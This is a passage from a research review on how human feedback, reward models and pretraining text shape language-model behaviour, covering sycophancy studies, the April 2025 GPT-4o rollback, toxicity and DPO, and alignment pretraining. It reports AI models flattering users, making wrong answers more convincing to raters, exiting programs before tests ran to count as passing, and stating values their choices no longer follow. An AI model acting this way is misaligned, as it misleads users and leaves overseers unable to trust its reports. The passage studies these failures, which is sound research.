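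log(P(raters prefer agreement) / P(raters prefer correction))

over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers is above zero.

This is an average of log-odds, so a simple count of wins can mislead. Suppose one agreeing answer competes with ten equally likely corrections. 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of the first nine, a log-odds of 0.20 each time. The tenth is excellent, and only 5% prefer the agreeing answer to it, a log-odds of −2.94. The average is −0.11, so the reward favours correction even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons. A few very well written corrections in the data could therefore do more good than many adequate ones.

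Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong, or had the user challenge a first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

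On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several samples made endorsement more common, and the effect grew with the number of samples. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made the model more truthful. So optimising against a typical reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question. In the one direct comparison of finished models, the version trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

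The researchers also derive a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would keep endorsement at its starting level but have not trained a model with it. The penalty would also require a program that can tell when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and training against an imperfect program risks the same exploitation the penalty is supposed to prevent.

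The discussion so far concerns questions with a right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) examines how models respond when users want advice about their own conduct. The study tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

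The models also affirmed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, counting only answers that clearly affirmed or rejected the act. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 answers did either, so explicit approval was nearer to one in ten of all answers.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right (by about 25%) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by about 10%). But they trusted it more and said they would be more likely to use it again. Their 2025 preprint of the same title reports that participants also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

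This is good evidence about what users reward, but weaker evidence about what made the 11 models sycophantic, since nobody outside the companies can inspect how the models were trained. A 9% difference is modest, though training can enlarge it. If raters favoured endorsing a false belief in 55% of their verdicts, a model that started by endorsing it 10% of the time would endorse it 45% of the time after complete training with β at 0.1.

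A model may come to agree with users more even if they don't reward agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on conversations in which they had rewritten the answers to sound warmer without changing the content. The warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

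Fine-tuning on cold, terse versions of the same answers caused no comparable loss, so the warmth was probably responsible. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that models learn the two habits together. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning and no human feedback, but their result suggests that a rater who always prefers the kinder of two accurate answers might still make the model less accurate.

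An answer that a user wants to hear can be bad for them even if it is true. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A soothing answer would probably earn a high rating. But a clinician would try not to feed the patient's need for reassurance, because treatment depends on the patient seeing that the feared outcome does not happen.

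### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that feedback produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A user cares whether they were right, while a hired rater reading the conversation may not. People who rate answers inside a chatbot are judging replies to their own prompts, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a model trained partly on such ratings.

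On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

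The update combined several changes, including the new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and better use of more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was general.

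This explanation is plausible and fits the later research, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the clicks had, or whether the update would have been acceptable without them.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

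The user trial was a poor safeguard for a more basic reason. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, and one of these had just become part of the reward. If users like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial because of that fault, so a useful test has to measure something that the reward does not.

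Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with flattery that users tire of, but it is less likely to help with the sycophancy Cheng and colleagues studied, because their participants wanted to come back to the sycophantic model. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it had stopped using clicks as a reward.

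### Reddit votes as a reward

Votes on a forum come mostly from onlookers, unlike clicks inside a chatbot, which come from the person who asked. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tested the effect of using such votes as the only reward. They collected about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. A small Llama model learned to predict these labels and was right 71% of the time. It then served as the reward model for six other models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

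The researchers trained each model in two ways. One version practised on ordinary chatbot conversations, so that Reddit influenced it only through the reward. The other practised on Reddit threads. In the table, a lower toxicity score is better, and so is a TruthfulQA score closer to zero. (TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.)

| Model | Toxicity: before | After chat | After Reddit | TruthfulQA: before | After chat | After Reddit |
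|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

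Training on ordinary chat lowered toxicity in five of the six models, which might surprise readers who expect Reddit's voters to reward abuse. It also made every model better at recognising jokes, but the best score was only 0.528 on a test where guessing would give about 0.5. Training on Reddit threads raised toxicity in three models and lowered it in the other three.

Truthfulness got worse in all six models after training on ordinary chat. This training included no Reddit comments, so the models cannot have picked up the misconceptions from them. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself works against accuracy, because a comment can earn upvotes by being funny or by saying what a community already believes. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, so the models had probably not just forgotten what they knew.

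This is the clearest example in the literature of judgements doing harm without bad text contributing, but it is less conclusive than Scott and Roberts suggest. Their claim that factuality fell in every condition holds for MMLU but not for TruthfulQA, on which the three Pythia models improved after training on Reddit threads. They also did not run the same training against a different reward, so we don't know how much of the loss comes from this kind of training in general. And the reward model got 29% of its labels wrong, so its errors could have contributed to the loss as well as the votes themselves.

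In another of their experiments, a more accurate reward model made one language model behave worse. They trained a second version of the reward model that was also given each comment's subreddit and posting time, and it predicted karma 3% to 4% better. But a Falcon model trained against it became more toxic than it was before training (0.100, up from 0.058) and more sycophantic, whereas training against the original reward model had reduced both. Results for a Pythia model were mixed. The researchers suggest that the extra details let the reward model predict a comment's popularity without learning much about the comment.

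The original reward model seemed to make most models slightly less sycophantic, though the effect was not statistically significant. Perhaps onlookers have less reason to reward agreement with the person who asked. Voters on r/AmITheAsshole readily tell posters they behaved badly in cases where chatbots often take the poster's side. A developer choosing between the two kinds of free feedback might therefore have to accept either more flattery or more popular misconceptions.

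### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters can also approve of a bad answer because they cannot tell that it is bad. This happens even to conscientious raters who do not enjoy flattery, and it becomes more common as models take on longer and more specialised work.

David Rein and colleagues showed in 2023 how hard it can be for an outsider to judge expert material. They had specialists write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, got 34% right (guessing would give 25%). Specialists in the same field got 65%. A rater from another field could hardly judge two answers to such a question reliably, and would have to go by something else, such as how confident each answer sounds. Tom Hosking and colleagues found in the same year that people noticed fewer factual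 errors in assertively written text.

Training on human approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this by giving people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but did not solve more of the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs whose mistakes were harder to spot. People could have done better with more time, but commercial raters work under time limits too.

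Companies increasingly hire experts as raters, which helps when the problem is that raters don't know enough. But the specialists in Rein's study still missed about a third of the questions in their own fields. An expert with five minutes to check a long computer program may also miss the same errors as a beginner.

Another option is to have a model help the rater. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than contractors the company paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. It also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real problems.

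Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. However, a program had checked the debaters' quotations against the story, and few real disputes come with a text that settles them. A critic trained on human approval may also become persuasive in the same way as the model it criticises.

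When a program can check the result, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training, developers don't need to rely on raters' approval, and flattery doesn't increase the reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a wrong answer still gets a high reward, the fault is in how someone specified the check, not in people's preferences.

Specifications have faults, and optimisation exploits them just as it exploits a reward model's errors. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that learned to make programs exit before the tests had run, which the checking system counted as a pass. A developer can fix such a loophole once somebody notices it. But Cheng and colleagues note that advice about someone's own conduct has no external answer to check it against. No test can establish whether a user should apologise to his sister, so a developer who wants a model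 to advise him well still has to rely on somebody's judgement, preferably not the user's alone.

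## How pretraining text limits or helps later feedback

Even good raters start with a model already shaped by its pretraining text. The strong reading of "garbage in, garbage out" is that no later training can repair what a model learned from bad text. The repairs tried in the brain rot study only partly worked, but none of them used human feedback. Better tests track one fault through both pretraining and later training, or change only the pretraining text.

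### What DPO leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the inside of GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, before and after DPO had made it less toxic. The model has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. A neuron adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's running representation of the text, so the neurons in one layer together add

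m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

where each v is a neuron's vector and each m is its activation, which depends on the text so far. Training can therefore change what a neuron adds or how strongly the neuron responds.

To find neurons that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They then picked the 128 vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these raised the probability of swearwords or insults. When the model completed 1,199 half-sentences that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations, subtracting just one of these vectors cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

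Lee and colleagues next trained GPT-2 with DPO, using pairs of texts made without human raters. In each pair, the preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation that a classifier had steered towards toxicity. The model's toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the vectors that promote insults hardly changed. They were activated less because many tiny changes elsewhere had moved the model's representation away from the regions that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

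Later work supports the conclusion but corrects the explanation of the mechanism. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, then measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma 2.

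The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, which left a net reduction. DPO therefore doesn't work by switching off a small set of toxic neurons. The vectors themselves stayed almost the same in all four models, as Lee and colleagues had found in one.

DPO more than halved the toxicity score in GPT-2 medium, so these results count against the strong claim if that claim is about what a model writes. They support a narrower claim, that the correction leaves the model's original ability to write toxic text in place. This matters in practice because further training, even for a harmless purpose, can weaken such corrections.

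### Adding 4chan to the pretraining text

If post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxic text, a developer might try to keep that text out of the pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added it deliberately. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4, the cleaned web corpus, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points. Every model got the same amount of C4, so the total rose with the 4chan share, from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained two models at each level to reduce the influence of chance.

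The researchers then tried four ways of making the models less toxic: an instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, DPO on the UltraFeedback comparisons, and steering. Steering needs no further training. It uses probes to find the 30 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that best separate toxic from harmless text, and shifts their activations away from toxicity as the model writes.

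They tested each model on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and on 3,000 of the half-sentences from Gehman's team. Perspective API scored the outputs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. The last two columns give the average next-token loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Half-sentences, clean | Half-sentences, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
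|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

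As the weak claim predicts, the base model whose pretraining text included 4chan was more toxic than the one pretrained on clean text. But after any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model. With DPO, it scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model, and its score on half-sentences was less than half the clean model's.

Supervised fine-tuning gave it an advantage of only about 2 points on each test. The researchers do not explain why this advantage is so much smaller than the one under DPO. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning examples came from general instruction datasets and only show a model what to write, while DPO also trains it away from rejected answers. But the UltraFeedback comparisons used for DPO were not about toxicity either, so the size of DPO's effect is surprising.

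Adding 4chan text helped only up to a point. After DPO, ToxiGen scores fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 33.9, 27.5 and then 26.9 as its share increased, but rose to 29.3 at 20%. Steering worked best when the share was 10%.

Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's writing. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it typically gave to the actual next token fell from about 7% to 4%. This damage is important context for the ToxiGen score of 2.6. Weak steering is a fairer comparison. It gave the 4chan model a lower ToxiGen score than strong steering gave the clean model, with much less damage. On the half-sentences, however, the clean model with strong steering scored lower (13.3 against 20.1), which contradicts the paper's claim that the weakly steered 4chan model beat every alternative.

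The 4chan text did not noticeably reduce general ability. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing would give 25%, were between 31% and 33% at every level.

### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues propose that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other things. A network has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

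entanglement of feature i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If the directions for toxicity and medical language overlap by 0.8, pushing a model's activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical language. With an overlap of 0.1, the same push would hardly affect medical language.

The first test used a toy network that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. When one kind of sequence was rare in the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. The gap closed as the researchers added more sequences of that kind.

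Probes were trained on every attention head in the language models to tell toxic from harmless text. They were more accurate in the model pretrained with 25% 4chan text than in the model pretrained without it, but only by about one percentage point on average. A few heads improved more, and those matter most because steering uses only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. However, this comparison used the model with 25% 4chan text, while the corrections worked best at around 10% to 15%.

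A clearer representation plausibly explains the steering results, since steering acts directly on internal directions. The DPO results are harder to explain. Under the reweighting formula, a model that starts with twice as many insults should also end with about twice as many, if the rewards are the same and training runs to completion. Li and colleagues found the opposite. Real DPO stops early and has to generalise from a limited set of pairs, so a model that separates toxic from harmless text more cleanly might generalise better, though they did not test this.

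The experiment did not include a model pretrained on C4 plus an equal amount of *civil* forum text, so some of the benefit could come from having more informal writing of any kind.

### How far to trust the 4chan result

The models were tiny by current standards and were trained on less than 0.5% as many tokens as Olmo 3. The researchers also picked the 10% model for their main comparison because it did best under steering on one of the tests they then reported. 4chan's abuse is unusually easy to recognise, so text that is harmful but polite might not teach a model such a clear distinction.

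The scoring is a bigger worry because Perspective API is biased against mentions of minorities, and ToxiGen consists of statements about such groups. A model that changed the subject could score well without being any more respectful. No human judged the outputs in the main comparison. An automated search for prompts that draw out harmful answers succeeded about 80% of the time against both unsteered models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could be chance with only 200 prompts.

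No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger model or another source of toxic text. The closest study is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. It used material that Maini's team had made by rewriting harmful pages with added context or turning them into refusals. One model trained on this material from the start. Others trained only on safe text until the material was added 20% or 60% of the way through training, and one never trained on it.

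With ordinary sampling, the base model that had read only safe text was the least safe, and those that got the treated material partway through were the safest. Introducing the material earlier also made it easier for a probe to tell safe text from harmful text, which fits Li's explanation. These results support the idea that a model benefits from learning about harmful text, and they agree with earlier studies that found drawbacks to strict filtering. They don't show that raw abusive text is useful, because the treated pages explained what was wrong with the harmful material. Models that got these pages earlier also read more of them, so the study can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

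A developer who wants these benefits would therefore do better to try labelled or rewritten harmful text before adding raw 4chan text. The raw text makes the base model worse, and the final model's behaviour then depends on the later correction lasting.

### Teaching a model how an AI behaves

Pretraining text also includes much writing about AI, from films with murderous computers to research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A model answering as "an AI assistant" could draw on this writing, just as it draws on forum threads to continue a quarrel. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each.

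The first model learned from ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a word filter to remove documents about AI, which took out about 9% of the text. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, such as news reports, stories and textbook chapters. In the third model's documents, an AI in a difficult situation acts against the interests of its developers or users. In the fourth model's documents, the AI considers doing so and decides against it.

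To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 dilemmas with two options each, based on writings about AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The extra documents covered the situations in the 2,671 dilemmas based on articles. The researchers wrote no documents for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option.

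| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions the examples did not cover. Filtering helped less. The researchers point out that the filtered model had almost never read about an AI in a high-stakes situation, so it had little relevant information to use when asked to choose. The good examples described both the temptation and the decision to reject it. Combining filtering with good examples had about the same effect as using good examples alone.

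All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but a difference remained. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text.

After this training, the model with bad examples also ended up better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers relate this to Li's result, since examples of bad conduct may give later training a clearer target. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, the harm persisted through the later stages of training.

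Adding good examples late in training also worked. The researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the good examples. After post-training, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for a model that had read such documents throughout. So a developer could try the method without pretraining a new model, though it lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

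These numbers are impressive, but the test was easy. The researchers wrote about 2,800 good documents for each article question, which is close to teaching the answers. The textbook questions guard against memorisation, but they have the same form and usually the same kind of right answer, so a model could do well by learning that an AI in a story picks the responsible-sounding option. The models were too weak for tests that required them to act over many steps. The researchers trained each model only once and used no reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that their post-training examples dealt mainly with harmful requests and toxicity rather than with deception or power-seeking. Post-training may have left the models' leanings in place because it hardly addressed them.

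### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later examples do address the same choice. They took base models of up to about 110 billion parameters and trained them further on documents about an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI follows a charter of seven rules in some models' documents and maximises profit in others'.

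The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. These examples did not favour either motive, so the motive a model followed depended on the text it had trained on earlier. When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on text about the charter. This result agrees with *Alignment Pretraining*.

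When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with assignments that put profit above the charter, the rate fell from 90% to 13%. Those 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The reverse test had a similar but weaker effect, and profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%. The altered charter model still recited the charter when asked and said it preferred following rules to making money. A developer who only interviewed the model would not have noticed that its choices no longer matched its stated position.

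Comparing 164 examples with 190 million tokens slightly exaggerates the difference, because the examples had exactly the same form as the test and the documents did not. Even so, the comparison suggests that pretraining text determines how a model behaves where later training is absent or ambiguous, and that this influence can fade quickly once later examples show different behavior. This counts against the strong claim, but also against the hope that good pretraining text will protect a model from careless fine-tuning.

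The effect also depends on the type of later training. After supervised fine-tuning, a smaller model trained on text about the charter scored 34 points higher than a control at following it, but the gain was only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning.

Pretraining can also affect how much a model loses in later training, even when no difference is visible beforehand. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, equal to about 1% of its earlier training data. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical supervised fine-tuning, these two copies refused harmful requests about equally often and had similar scores on other tests.

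Both copies then went through the same DPO on UltraFeedback. This made them refuse harmful requests less often, presumably because those comparisons mostly reward helpful answers. Averaged over three runs, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 points in the copy with safety text. Safety text protected the model only if it came last. The effect nearly vanished when the final batch was a tiny fraction of the model's training text, so it is doubtful that the same amount would help a commercial model.

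A third copy was trained on essays, rules and surveys about how AI should behave, and these gave it little or no protection. Baines and colleagues found something similar. Their charter documents included worked examples of rules that were missing from the later fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced these examples with descriptions, the documents helped less with those rules. A statement of principles may therefore be a poor substitute for text that shows someone applying them.

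### Reward models with inherited leanings

The reward model, which is supposed to reflect raters' judgements, is itself a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it keeps some of the leanings it acquired during pretraining.

The researchers studied ten leading public reward models, some built from Meta's Llama models and the others from Google's Gemma models. They had each reward model score a list of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. The researchers then used a word list compiled by psychologists to sort the answers into agency (words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

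Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. An earlier study by some of the same researchers also found a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built from Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

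The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words. To compare two language models directly, the researchers scored each word by

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The second factor is the reward that would turn one model into the other, by the same formula that underlies DPO. The first factor stops words that neither model would ever say from dominating the list. If "Love" had a probability of 0.6 in Gemma and 0.2 in Llama, for example, its score would be 0.4 × −1.10, or about −0.44. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the models.

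To see whether more comparisons would remove the leaning, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings. On a set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On another set, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it.

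That isn't always enough. A reward model made from Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and it still differed from the Llama version after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

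This is probably because raters rarely choose between love and freedom, so the comparisons do little to change how the reward model ranks them. Bhatia's team found the same limit in assistants' political positions.

Suppose an assistant would mention freedom in 60% of its answers to some question and love in the other 40%. Its reward model scores the freedom answers 0.2 points higher because of a bias inherited from pretraining, not because any rater preferred them. With β at 0.1, complete training multiplies the odds of mentioning freedom by e², or about 7.4, and raises the share of answers that mention it to 92%. If the assistant and the reward model came from the same base model, as is common, pretraining would have influenced the result twice, through the assistant's starting probabilities and the reward model's scores.

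The evidence does not fully support this example. Christian and colleagues did not train an assistant with any of these reward models, so the effect on its answers is unknown. One-word answers to odd questions are also a narrow measure of values. The researchers started their training experiments from versions of Llama and Gemma that their developers had already post-trained. The purely pretrained versions showed the same split, so pretraining is the most likely source, but post-training may have added to it.

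The finding suggests an easy check. A developer could train two reward models from different base models on the same comparisons and look for questions where they rank answers differently. The raters' verdicts probably did not settle those questions, so the developer could then ask raters about them directly.
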